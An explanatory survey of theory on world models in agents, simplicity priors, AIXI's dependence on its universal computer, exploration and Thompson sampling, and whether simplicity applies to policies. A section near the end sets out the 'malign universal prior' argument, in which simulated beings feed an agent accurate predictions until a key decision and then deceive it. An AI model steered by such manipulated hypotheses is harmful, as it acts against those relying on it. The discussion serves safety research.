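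Lu and colleagues therefore test single transitions. Their goals ask for exactly r successes or exactly r + 1 successes in N attempts. The larger number is more likely when p is greater than (r + 1)/(N + 1), so the point where the agent switches places p between two neighbouring multiples of 1/(N + 1). If the agent passes the test for a transition with δ below ½, the error for that transition is at most

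1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

The table compares the bounds for the north door, with δ = 0.1.

| Source of the bound | Ten attempts | A thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|
| *General agents contain world models* (deterministic agents) | 0.133 | 0.013 |
| Cifuentes (agents that may choose at random) | 0.315 | 0.018 |
| Lu and colleagues (certified transitions only) | 0.077 | 0.021 |

Certification gives the best guarantee for short tests. Its guarantee is worse for long tests because the term with δ does not shrink as the number of attempts grows.

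An agent with an incomplete model can be reliable for some goals and unreliable for others in the same environment. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues had such an agent move through a maze of 625 cells. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. It often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification.

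The test is limited in practice because the examiner must already know the true probability of each transition, or have a good estimate of it. The examiner can use it to find where an agent's knowledge is sound, but not to learn anything new about the environment. Lu and colleagues prove that where an agent performs badly, its behaviour can also fit a false model, so its choices alone do not reveal the true one.

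### Are the goals too artificial?

The theorem states its goals in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions such as "next" and "eventually". Harwood and colleagues object that these goals feel unnatural, and that being able to achieve them amounts to modelling the individual transition probabilities. For example, one such goal would be for a delivery robot to get through a door at most seven times out of ten, which nobody asks for in practice. On this view, the theorem comes close to assuming its conclusion, since an agent that can answer every question about a probability already knows that probability. Harwood and colleagues study agents that maximise a single reward, whose optimal policies carry far less information.

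Richens and colleagues point out that engineers commonly use temporal logic to give agents instructions. Their proof needs only a small set of goals, and they expect that other sets of tasks would work too.

Ordinary deliveries can also narrow down the probability that the door is open. Going north is better than going south if that probability exceeds γ⁵. Suppose the robot serves customers with different degrees of patience. The threshold is 0.774 for a customer with γ = 0.95 and 0.815 for one with γ = 0.96. If the robot correctly goes north for the first and south for the second, the probability must be between 77.4% and 81.5%. Customers with values of γ between these two would narrow the range further.

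The objection therefore affects how widely the theorem applies, but the result does not depend on the logical notation. An agent must learn a probability only as precisely as its goals test it. Nayebi makes the same point about memory, noting that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states its goals never test.

### When the environment changes

Coping with changes to the building itself requires more knowledge than coping with new goals inside it. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that can solve a decision task under a large enough set of shifts in its environment must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, whatever its training or architecture. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and so what would happen if someone changed one of them.

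Suppose a lamp above the north door is lit on exactly the days when the door is open. Either the door switches on the lamp, or the lamp's circuit releases the lock. In both cases the robot finds "lit and open" on 80% of days and "unlit and shut" on 20%, so the transition probabilities are the same. A robot that knows these probabilities can plan for any goal in the building as it is now.

Now an electrician disconnects the lamp. If the door controlled the lamp, the door still opens on 80% of days, and the impatient robot should go north for an expected reward of 0.47. If the lamp controlled the door, the door stays shut, and the robot should go south for 0.35. A robot that is wrong about which controlled which loses an expected 0.12 a day in the first case and 0.35 in the second. To act well after the change, the robot needs to know the direction of control, which made no difference to any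 goal before the change. Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

Nayebi shows that even perfect transition probabilities describe what will happen if the agent acts in a certain way, but in general not what would have happened on the same occasion if it had acted differently. Suppose two doors are each open on half of all days, and the robot tries one and finds it shut. If a single switch always opens one door and shuts the other, the robot would have found the other door open had it tried that one instead. If the doors are independent, it would have found the other door open with probability ½. Each door on its own is open half the time in both cases, so the transition probabilities for trying either door don't distinguish between them.

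### Simplifying without knowing the goal

Some details are safe to remove whatever the goal turns out to be. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study what can be left out of a simulated world used to test an AI agent before its release. Accurate simulations take a lot of computation, and the testers may know nothing about how the agent works or what it will try to do. They can still leave out anything that could never affect what the agent observes, whatever actions it takes.

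Suppose a robot unloads a stack of 20 numbered parcels, ten heavy and ten light, in random order. It removes them one at a time, and its scale registers only "heavy" or "light". A full model represents the order of the parcels, which has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possibilities. But the robot's predictions depend only on how many parcels of each kind remain. Each count can be anything from 0 to 10, so 11 × 11 = 121 states are enough. The smaller model works as well as the full one for any goal whose achievement the robot could recognise with its scale. If someone gives the robot a camera that can read the numbers, the smaller model can no longer predict everything the robot observes.

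This kind of simplification is more cautious than one based on a known goal. The robot with the red and blue parking bays could merge them because its deliveries were the same from both. Without a known goal, it can merge them only if it couldn't notice any difference between them, including colour.

Rosas and colleagues find a basic trade-off between efficiency and interpretability, so no single world model is best in every respect. They give separate procedures for building models that use the least memory, mark the limits of what an agent could learn, or let a tester trace the causes of a bad outcome. A model can therefore be detailed enough for the agent but too simple for its users. In the storeroom, the 121-state model is efficient, but if parcel 7 leaks, the model can't show where the parcel was.

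### Two doors

A merger that works for only some goals is riskier. Suppose two storerooms have doors side by side, five steps from the robot, and each room has a drop box for parcels. While the robot only delivers parcels, a model that merges the doors into one is value equivalent to the building and saves memory. Then someone asks for toner, which is always behind the right-hand door. With the merged model, the robot must pick a door at random, so it earns an average of 0.30 per request instead of 0.59.

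What happens next depends on whether a prior or a restriction led the robot to merge the doors. Suppose its simplest hypothesis is that the doors are alike, each with probability ½ of having toner behind it on any trip. "Always behind the left door" and "always behind the right door" each take six more bits, so they each start with 1/64 of the simple hypothesis's weight. Every trip then doubles the weight of the right-door hypothesis relative to the simple one.

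| Robot | Expected loss over 100 requests |
|---|---|
| Simplicity prior, averages over all hypotheses | 0.30 |
| Simplicity prior, acts on the most probable hypothesis | 2.1 |
| Can represent only one door | 30 |

The robot that averages over its hypotheses needs only one trip. Whichever door it tries, the result rules out the left-door hypothesis. The simple hypothesis favors neither door, so the small weight on "always behind the right door" is enough to make the robot choose the right door from then on. The robot that acts on the most probable hypothesis chooses at random for seven trips, until the right-door hypothesis becomes more probable than the simple one. The restricted robot never improves, because no evidence can raise the weight of a hypothesis it can't represent.

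The robot can correct errors caused by the prior only if its records still distinguish the doors. If its program stores "went through a door, found no toner" without noting which door, the robot is as badly off as the restricted one.

Knowledge that seems useless may also be worth having if the agent could be given new goals. The robot in the lobby could ignore the adverts because they had no effect on its reward. But if a later request might concern the adverts, learning them may not be a waste.

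### Accurate models with short descriptions

These theorems require a model to predict accurately, but it can still be short if the environment follows compact laws. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 combinations of state and action and 1,900 free parameters. If the parameters follow no pattern, storing each to within 0.01 takes about 11,000 bits. But if the states form a ring, and action j moves the robot j places round it with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it is, this one sentence gives all the probabilities exactly. The robot still has to tell all the states apart, as in the tower with patternless rewards.

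In such an environment, a simplicity prior helps a general agent to learn. To estimate a probability of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.01, the robot needs 0.8 × 0.2/0.01² = 1,600 attempts. If it estimates the success rate of each of the 100 combinations separately, it needs 160,000 attempts. Once it has accepted the law, it can pool attempts from all the combinations and needs only 1,600 in total. If one motor is faulty in one place, the law needs an exception. It takes about seven bits to specify which of the 100 combinations the exception applies to, and a few more to describe the fault. The prior makes the robot slower to accept the exception but does not prevent it from doing so.

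In an environment without such laws, no short model is accurate enough for an agent with many goals, and preferring short descriptions doesn't change that. The agent must learn the probabilities one by one or give up some of its goals. Richens and colleagues similarly expect that in real environments, training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model.

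## When the agent's own choices decide what it learns

The delivery robot could read the door's log every evening, whichever corridor it had taken, so a poor prior set it back by a week or two at most. Without the log, it learns about the door only by going north. If it starts out nearly certain that the door is shut, it goes south every day and sees no evidence about the door. A robot that only had to predict whether the door was open, and then saw the door, would soon correct the same prior.

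### An option the agent never tries

Suppose an agent has a known option that gives a reward of 0.5 at every step forever. An untried option gives a reward of either 1 at every step or 0 at every step, and the agent can't switch back after choosing it. If the agent assigns a weight of p to the good case, the untried option has an expected reward of p per step. An agent that assigns more than half the weight to the bad case therefore keeps the known option.

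When the agent chooses the known option, it learns nothing about the untried one. The known option pays 0.5 whether the untried option pays 1 or 0, so both hypotheses give the same probability to everything the agent sees, and Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. The agent therefore makes the same choice at every later step. If the untried option pays 1, the agent loses 0.5 per step forever. A one-bit difference in a simplicity prior can cause this. If "pays 1" takes one bit more to write down than "pays 0", the prior probability p that the untried option pays 1 is 1/3, so its expected payoff is 1/3, which is less than 0.5.

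Trying the option is cheaper if the agent can go back after one bad step. With a discount factor of γ, trying it is then worth

p × 1/(1 − γ) + (1 − p) × 0.5γ/(1 − γ),

compared with 0.5/(1 − γ) for the known option. Suppose the good hypothesis takes k more bits than the bad one, so that p = 1/(1 + 2ᵏ). The agent tries the option only if 2ᵏ is less than 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps it looks ahead. An agent that looks ten steps ahead will overcome a handicap of three bits but not four, and one that looks a hundred steps ahead will overcome six but not seven. Each further bit requires it to look twice as far ahead.

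### AIXI and the measure it maximises

AIXI is the best-known theoretical agent with a simplicity prior. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to extend Solomonoff's theory from prediction to action. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define it as the policy π that maximises V_ξ(π), where

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ).

Here aₜ is the agent's action at step t, and eₜ is the observation and reward it then receives. ν is an environment, and ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) is the probability of those observations and rewards in ν if the agent takes those actions. K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum Σ_ν runs over all computable environments, and the mixture ξ is AIXI's world model. V_ξ(π) is the discounted reward that π would earn on average if ξ were the real environment, rescaled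 so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a value of 1.

The measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 gives a policy the score

Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) × V_ν(π),

which is its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. AIXI has the highest possible score. But this follows from the definitions, because averaging the rewards over the environments gives the same number as calculating the reward in the averaged environment. Υ(π) is therefore equal to V_ξ(π), the quantity that AIXI maximises by definition, as Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out. An agent with any other prior would also come top on a scale that used its own prior. AIXI's score therefore gives no independent reason to prefer simple environments.

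Solomonoff's error bound gives a different kind of reason to use a simplicity prior, at least for prediction. It limits a predictor's errors in each computable environment, and changing the universal computer raises that limit only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that nothing similar holds for AIXI. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, but in general it doesn't learn what rewards other actions would have brought.

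### The indifference prior and the dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing universal computers on which AIXI behaves badly. One of these computers is built for an agent that has two possible actions, 0 and 1, and cares only about its first m steps. Before running a program, the computer reads m extra random bits, one for each step. If a step's bit is 1, it swaps the agent's action for the other one. The program therefore receives a random action whatever the agent chooses, and the agent's observations have the same probabilities under every policy. All policies are then equally good under this *indifference prior*. An agent that cared about more than m steps would no longer be indifferent.

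The *dogmatic prior* works for any lifetime. Given any computable policy π, such as "always go south", and an ordinary universal mixture ξ, Leike and Hutter add an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, and gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from π. They give this environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε) and ξ a weight of ε/(1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the prior is still universal.

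Suppose ε is 0.01, so the punishing environment has a weight of 99%. As long as the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture assign its observations the same probability, and the weight stays at 99%. If the agent departs from π, it expects nothing from the punishing environment and at most 1 from ξ, for a weighted average of at most 0.01. If it keeps following π, it expects the value ξ assigns to π. It therefore follows π as long as that value is above 0.01, even if another policy would earn a hundred times as much.

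Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and π gets one digit in three right. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI does worse than guessing by coin toss. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem, because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect its choice.

Leike's thesis also shows how AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI, can fail. AIXItl runs only programs that come with a proof that they don't overstate the rewards they will earn. Leike describes a universal computer that first searches for a contradiction in arithmetic and would output an impossible reward estimate if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search finds nothing and the computer gives the same outputs as an ordinary one. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl can't verify any program and therefore runs none.

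These priors also undermine the measure of intelligence. Whichever universal computer the measure uses, basing AIXI's prior on some other one would bring its score arbitrarily close to the minimum. And for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some choice of universal computer for the measure brings the policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Wald's notion of admissibility doesn't help either, because it excludes no policy when all computable environments are considered. In the small decision problem with the door's log, it at least excluded the rule that went north exactly when the log looked bad. Suppose a rival does better than a given policy in some environment. The two must choose differently at some point, and some computable environment leads the agent to the first such point, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the given policy's action and 0 forever after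 the rival's.

### Looking for a natural computer

Leike and Hutter agree that these computers are unnatural, but they found no satisfactory definition of "natural" that could be used to exclude them and avoid the problem. In 2010, Markus Müller considered how likely a random program is to make one universal computer imitate another. He hoped that repeating this process would lead to a stable distribution that gave each computer an objective weight, but he found that no such distribution exists.

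Another idea is to accept a computer only if it and a chosen reference computer can each imitate the other with a short interpreter. The table gives upper limits on the interpreter lengths for the three constructions.

| Construction | Interpreter for the bad computer, on the reference computer | Interpreter for the reference computer, on the bad computer |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, 250 steps | Must specify the number 250 | 250 bits |
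| Dogmatic prior, ε = 0.01 | Must specify the policy and ε | 7 bits |
| The trap for AIXItl | Must specify the axioms of arithmetic | 0 bits |

(Each interpreter in the middle column also needs a fixed number of bits to describe the reference computer.) A seven-bit difference adds at most seven bits to the total loss in pure prediction, but it can determine everything an acting agent ever does. The test excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, but not a dogmatic prior for a simple policy such as "always go south". It also doesn't settle which reference computer to choose, as Leike and Hutter note.

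### Why AIXI stops exploring

Even with a natural computer, AIXI would not learn everything it needs. A policy is asymptotically optimal if its expected future value approaches the best possible value over time in every environment under consideration. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal under any universal prior.

Leike's version of the proof uses an environment with two actions. One always gives a reward of ½. The other starts an expedition that gives no reward and lasts so long that, after discounting, almost none of the agent's future reward is left when it ends. Suppose AIXI kept starting expeditions forever. At the start of each late expedition, its true expected reward would be close to zero, and so would its own estimate, because AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy. But AIXI's beliefs give the true environment some fixed weight w, and in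 that environment it could get ½ by not exploring. It must therefore expect at least w/2 from its best policy, which contradicts an estimate close to zero. So AIXI eventually stops exploring for good.

Another environment is identical up to that point, but from then on the exploratory action leads to a reward of 1 per step. AIXI never discovers this, so it falls short of the best value by ½ forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

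AIXI's failure depends on the breadth of its prior. Bayesian planning is asymptotically optimal if the agent considers only MDPs in which it can get from any state to any other, and if it looks further ahead as time passes. The agent can then recover from any mistake, and exploration takes up a shrinking share of its planning horizon. With a fixed horizon, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in these environments.

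### Forcing the agent to explore

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp algorithm makes a Bayesian agent explore for a full planning horizon whenever it expects to gain more than a set amount of information. If the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's running time, the agent's average shortfall from optimal performance approaches zero, regardless of which universal computer defines its prior.

But BayesExp may have to take actions that it already believes are very harmful or dangerous. In the building with the open lift shaft, it would eventually have to find out what was behind the warning sign. Leike, using wording that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested, says that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. Under this criterion, getting caught in the trap isn't even a failure, because all actions at the bottom of the lift shaft are equally bad, so whatever the robot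 does there is optimal.

Exploration depends more on the reward in Thompson sampling, the posterior sampling method that Arumugam and Van Roy combined with compression. The agent repeatedly draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts on it for a while. Leike proves that the agent's expected shortfall approaches zero in any countable set of environments it considers. If the environment also lets the agent recover from mistakes, and the agent's discounting meets some mild conditions, its average regret approaches zero too.

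Suppose, in the example of the untried option, that the agent can go back and that the good hypothesis takes four more bits, so p is 1/17. An agent that draws a new hypothesis at every step tries the option after 16 steps on average. The table shows the expected loss over 1,000 steps.

| Agent | Loss if the option is good | Loss if it is bad | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian planner that looks ten steps ahead | 500 | 0 | 29.4 |
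| Thompson sampling | 8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Bayesian planner that counts all 1,000 steps equally | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Thompson sampling does far better than the short-sighted planner, but the comparison is a little unfair because that planner wasn't optimizing for most of the 1,000 steps. A Bayesian planner that does optimize for them tries the option immediately.

If the agent can't go back, Thompson sampling does badly. Sooner or later it samples the good hypothesis and takes the option, and under its own prior it then has a 16 in 17 chance of getting zero reward forever. Its expected long-run reward is 1/17 per step, when it could have had 0.5.

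Thompson sampling can also explore too much for a small improvement. In an example like one of Leike's, a safe option gives a reward of 0.99, and one of 100 other options gives 1 while the rest give 0. Over 100 steps, an agent that stays with the safe option gets a total reward 1 lower than if it had always chosen the best option. Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the other options before it finds the best one, so its total is about 50 lower.

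### What a simplicity prior contributes to Thompson sampling

Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy derived a regret bound that depends on the prior, in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014). Let A* be the best action, which the agent doesn't know, and H(A*) its entropy under the prior, by the same formula as for the entropy of an optimal policy. The expected regret over T steps, averaged over the prior, is then at most

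√(Γ × H(A*) × T).

As in Arumugam and Van Roy's bound, Γ limits the ratio of squared regret to information gained. Here, the information is measured as the bits gained in one step about which action is best. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) interprets this ratio as roughly how much regret the agent incurs to gain each bit. The agent can gain at most H(A*) bits in total, and the limit on its total regret is largest when it gains them at an even rate, which gives the formula. For the untried option with p = 1/17, the entropy is 0.32 bits and Γ is 0.16. Over 1,000 steps, the bound is 7.2, while the expected regret is 0.9.

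A simplicity prior lowers the bound if it makes some actions much more likely than others to be the best. If 1,024 actions are equally likely to be the best, the entropy is 10 bits. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the entropy is about 2 bits, and the bound is less than half as large for the same Γ.

But the bound is an average over the prior. An option in thirtieth place on that list has a weight of about one in a billion, so the average would hardly change if the agent never found it. The smaller bound is useful only if the good options tend to be near the top of the list. With infinitely many actions, the entropy can be infinite even though Thompson sampling may still work well. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) gives a near-optimal guarantee for one standard problem of this kind.

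If the best action changes over time, the agent has to keep learning. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) replaces the entropy with an entropy rate, the average number of new bits needed per step to describe the sequence of best actions. If the better of two corridors changes at random on 1% of days, this rate is 0.08 bits a day. If it changes on a fixed timetable, the rate is zero, because the past best actions eventually reveal the next one.

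### How recent work describes AIXI

Leike concluded in 2016 that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of prior. Later work still treats AIXI as the standard theoretical ideal, but is more careful about the sense in which it is optimal. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Hutter, Legg and Orseau, calls AIXI the best understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. The paper specifies that AIXI earns the most reward on average under its prior, but not necessarily the most in each environment. It also acknowledges that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in this one.

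They are more positive than Leike about exploration. They say that AIXI handles it automatically, exploring when the information seems likely to be useful and stopping once it is certain enough. But Orseau's theorem shows that AIXI can become certain enough to stop and still be wrong about an action it no longer takes.

Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of universal computer may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources. Such data could help an agent as the log helped the robot. The agent could learn the reward for the untried option from a recording of someone else taking it. A recording wouldn't necessarily refute a dogmatic prior, though, because an agent with such a prior can still expect that it alone would be punished for taking the option.

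AIXI also has no hypothesis that includes itself or agents like it, because its hypotheses are all computable and it isn't. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that predict their own actions as part of the world. These agents still use a Solomonoff prior, but over whole universes that include the agent. This prior favours universes in which agents resemble each other, because one description can then cover several agents. An agent that plays against an exact copy of itself can therefore take its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. This addresses AIXI's failure to include itself in its hypotheses, but the prior's weights still depend on the choice of universal computer.

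### Hypotheses with inhabitants

Leike and Hutter built their bad priors on purpose. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has argued that an ordinary universal prior may also be dangerous, because some of its hypotheses contain agents who try to influence its predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops his argument, which has these premises:

- Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of them.
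- Some of these beings want to influence other universes, and realise that agents elsewhere make decisions with a universal prior.
- They can control the part of their universe that a short program would read out as a prediction, and they can work out what data those agents have seen.
- The resulting hypotheses are not much longer than the true one, which has to describe the real universe and also locate the agent's sensors in it.

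If all this is true, these hypotheses fit the agent's past data and have considerable weight. The beings can predict accurately until the agent faces an important decision, then give a false prediction that leads it to do what they want.

The last premise depends on how many bits each hypothesis takes, and nobody knows the real figures. As an invented example, suppose the true hypothesis takes 100 bits for the laws of physics and 250 to locate the robot's sensor. A rival takes 100 bits for the laws of another universe, 50 for the place where its inhabitants write their predictions, and 150 to pick out the robot's sensor from the many they imitate. The rival is then 50 bits shorter and has about 10¹⁵ times the weight of the true hypothesis. If picking out the robot's sensor took 220 bits instead, the rival would have only about a millionth of the true hypothesis's weight. Supporters of the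 argument expect this step to take few bits, because the inhabitants would concentrate on sensors that feed into important decisions.

Solomonoff's error bound still applies, so hypotheses like this can cause only a limited number of wrong predictions before the data discredit them. That may be tolerable for a pure predictor, but an agent that acts on even one wrong prediction may do something it can't undo.

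One objection is that the inhabitants live inside one program but have to foresee the result of an average over all programs. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, points out that the argument therefore works only if understanding the prior well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. One reply there is that such differences are common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. For instance, a formula gives the sum of the first million whole numbers without a million additions. Whether a similar shortcut exists for the universal prior is unknown.

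A real agent would also have limited computing time. It could not simulate a whole universe, so it would rely on rougher models such as "the door is open on 80% of days", which have no inhabitants. This avoids the problem for a delivery robot, but it is less reassuring for an agent powerful enough to consider detailed simulations of other reasoners.

Finally, an agent could adopt a policy of ignoring every hypothesis in which someone else produces its data in order to influence it. It would have to recognise these hypotheses, which may be hard because a short program for the laws of a universe does not list its inhabitants.

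## Whether the argument for simple models extends to simple plans

A simplicity prior applies to an agent's beliefs, but people also recommend simplicity in plans, such as keeping rules short and being wary of exceptions. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, asked whether this advice has a theoretical basis of its own, an Occam's razor for policies like the one for hypotheses.

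His doubt comes from a difference between probability and value. Weights must add up to 1, so if the robot gives more weight to the Wednesday timetable, it must take that weight from other hypotheses. Only a few hypotheses can have short codewords, for the same reason. Values have no such limit, so if the robot learns that the north corridor is worth 0.55 instead of 0.47, the south corridor is still worth 0.35. The reward also doesn't depend on how the robot stores its policy. "Go north except on Wednesdays" earns as much as a table that lists the same choices for each weekday.

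### From a short model to a short policy

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, replied that simple models lead to simple policies anyway. An agent with a simplicity prior that uses Thompson sampling will usually draw a short model and follow the best policy for it. If a model M, including its rewards, takes K(M) bits, the best policy for it satisfies

K(π*_M) ≤ K(M) + c.

This holds because "find the best policy for the following model", followed by the model, is a complete description of the policy. The instruction is the same for every model, so its length c is constant. If c is 60 bits, the best policy for a 20-bit model of the door has a description of at most 80 bits.

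Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proves a similar bound for deterministic environments that run for t steps. In these environments, the policy may need an additional K(t) bits to specify the number of steps, but K(t) is very small for a round number such as a million.

The bound explains why an agent with a simplicity prior often ends up with simple policies, but it gives the agent no separate reason to prefer them. An agent that also penalised long policies would count the same complexity twice.

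The bound also ignores computing time. If the robot uses the basement server's 100-bit program as its model, its best policy takes at most 160 bits, but the robot could never run it in time. To earn as much with a policy it can run, it needs the 270-bit calendar. Hernández-Orallo points out that knowing the rules of chess doesn't make it easy to work out the best move, and his bound fails for measures of complexity that count running time. Kosoy raises the problem too. If the agent replaces the exhaustive search with a heuristic h, its policy takes at most about K(M) + K(h) bits but may no longer be the best.

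Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, show how large this gap can be. Suppose a door has 100 switches and opens when their positions meet every condition on a list, such as "switch 3 is up, or switch 17 is down, or switch 58 is up". The robot can quickly check any setting, but nobody knows a fast method for finding one that works. This is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete. Feng and Zhong build MDPs around such problems and show that a neural network of moderate size with a fixed number of layers can represent the model but, given a standard assumption about hard problems, cannot represent the best policy. In another class of MDPs, the model and the best policy are both easy to represent and only the values are hard to represent. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023)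 finds a similar gap between models and values.

A preference for quick policies can therefore make an agent perform worse. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that on some tasks, policies with more computing time do arbitrarily better than policies with less.

### A complicated world with a one-line policy

A short model guarantees a short policy, but a policy can be short even when the model is long. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 junctions with three exits each, and the exits lead to other junctions without any pattern. Naming a junction takes about 10 bits, so a complete map takes about 1,000 × 3 × 10 = 30,000 bits. At every junction, an arrow points along the shortest route to the office, so the best policy for delivering parcels there is to follow the arrows.

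Hernández-Orallo gives a similar example, in which the observations follow no pattern and the agent only has to copy each one. Its policy is very simple, even though its actions are as patternless as its observations. In the hospital example, the policy is far easier to represent than the model, whereas Feng and Zhong suggest that models are the easiest to represent, followed by policies and then values. But unlike the map, the policy is useful only for deliveries to the office.

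A policy can have a short description even if it chooses different actions in different states. Suppose a robot's battery has 100 levels, and the robot should recharge whenever the level is below 20. A table with one choice for each level takes 100 bits, but naming the threshold takes about seven. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) measures policies by the number of bits needed to describe the boundaries between regions where the agent acts differently.

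The best policy may also be much longer than one that is nearly as good. In one of Hernández-Orallo's illustrations, the best policy has a complexity of 30, but policies with a complexity of 14 earn almost as much.

### Choosing a policy from noisy trials

Another reply to Demski is that agents usually have to estimate the values of their policies from trials, so a bad policy can get the highest estimate by luck, as happened when the robot tried ten routes twice each.

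The Occam bound has a counterpart for this case. Suppose every run earns between 0 and 1, the agent's score for a policy is its average over m independent runs, and a code fixed in advance gives the policy L bits. By Hoeffding's inequality, the score exceeds the policy's true value by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2mε²). Adding up these chances with the Kraft inequality, as before, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy is worth at least its score minus

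√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

With 200 runs and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.13 for a 5-bit policy and 0.31 for a 50-bit policy, so the longer policy has to score 0.18 higher to have the better guarantee. With 20,000 runs, it has to score only 0.018 higher.

This is the best answer to Demski's question. Raising the value of one policy does not lower the value of the others, but evidence about values is limited, and an agent needs more of it to compare more policies. Like the Occam bound, this answer works with any code fixed in advance. It gives no reason to penalise long policies once the agent knows their values.

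### What engineers do

Another participant objected that engineers don't treat policies and predictors alike. They often train predictors with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights in a neural network and tends to make its output simpler. Popular algorithms for training policies, such as PPO and SAC, instead use an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for choosing actions more randomly. On this view, an agent needs a simple rule for predicting an action's reward, but its rule for choosing actions doesn't have to be simple.

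The best test of this objection predates the discussion. In *Regularization Matters in Policy Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2019) trained policies with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid walk. They counted a method as an improvement if its average return, minus one standard deviation, beat the average return without it and passed a minimum score. An L2 penalty on the policy network improved results in 53% of the combinations of algorithm and task, compared with 44% for an entropy bonus. On the six harder tasks, the figures were 67% and 58%. In a further comparison on six tasks, the L2 penalty helped in 58% of cases when it applied only to the policy network and in 17% when it applied only to the network that predicts values, which is the opposite of what the objection would lead one to expect.

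On one humanoid task, PPO gave these results:

| Addition to training | Return | Entropy of the policy | Size of the policy's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,485 | −10.3 | 30.7 |
| Entropy bonus | 3,805 | 4.5 | 31.0 |
| L2 penalty | 8,148 | 8.1 | 8.7 |

The L2 penalty made the policy even more random than the entropy bonus did, so a policy with smaller weights can also be more random.

Liu and colleagues think small weights keep the agent from overfitting to the situations it has met, and perhaps also make training easier. They tuned the strength of each penalty, which gave training with a penalty some advantage over training without one, but the main results held when they varied the other settings. Dropout, another restraint on the network, switches off random parts of it during training, and it made results worse in 44% of cases.

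The entropy bonus need not be a preference for complicated policies either. *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) finds that in some environments the bonus smooths the relation between a policy's parameters and its reward, so training can take larger steps. By some measures, a random policy is also very simple. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures complexity by the mutual information between states and actions, which is how much the state reveals about what the agent will do. A robot that tosses a coin at the junction has zero complexity, as does one that always goes north, while one that goes south only on Wednesdays has a complexity of 0.72 bits.

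*SimBa* (2024) later described a network design that favours simple functions, for both the policy and the value predictor. With this design, SAC kept improving on three humanoid tasks as the networks grew from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters. But since both networks use the design, the result doesn't show which of them benefits from it.

### Planning as inference

Steve Byrnes, another AI alignment researcher, suggested that the two razors are really one. An agent can treat its own actions as uncertain events in its world model and ask which actions it probably took, given that things went well. By Bayes' rule,

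P(plan | success) ∝ P(plan) × P(success | plan).

If the prior P(plan) favours short plans, the agent will favour them too.

Demski replied that this assumes the bias without justifying it. A small example supports him. Suppose an agent knows that a short plan succeeds on 50% of days and that a plan five bits longer succeeds on 90%. Under the prior, the short plan is 32 times as probable as the long one. If the agent assumes a single success, the short plan is still about 18 times as probable, so an agent that picks the more probable plan picks the worse one. If it assumes six successes in a row, the long plan comes out slightly ahead. The strength of the bias therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of what to count as success. More data can correct a prior over models, but it can't correct this bias, because the agent already knows the exact success rates.

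Byrnes argues mainly that such methods work well in practice. He compares them to Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method of the Go program AlphaGo. But a method can work well for reasons unrelated to a preference for short plans.

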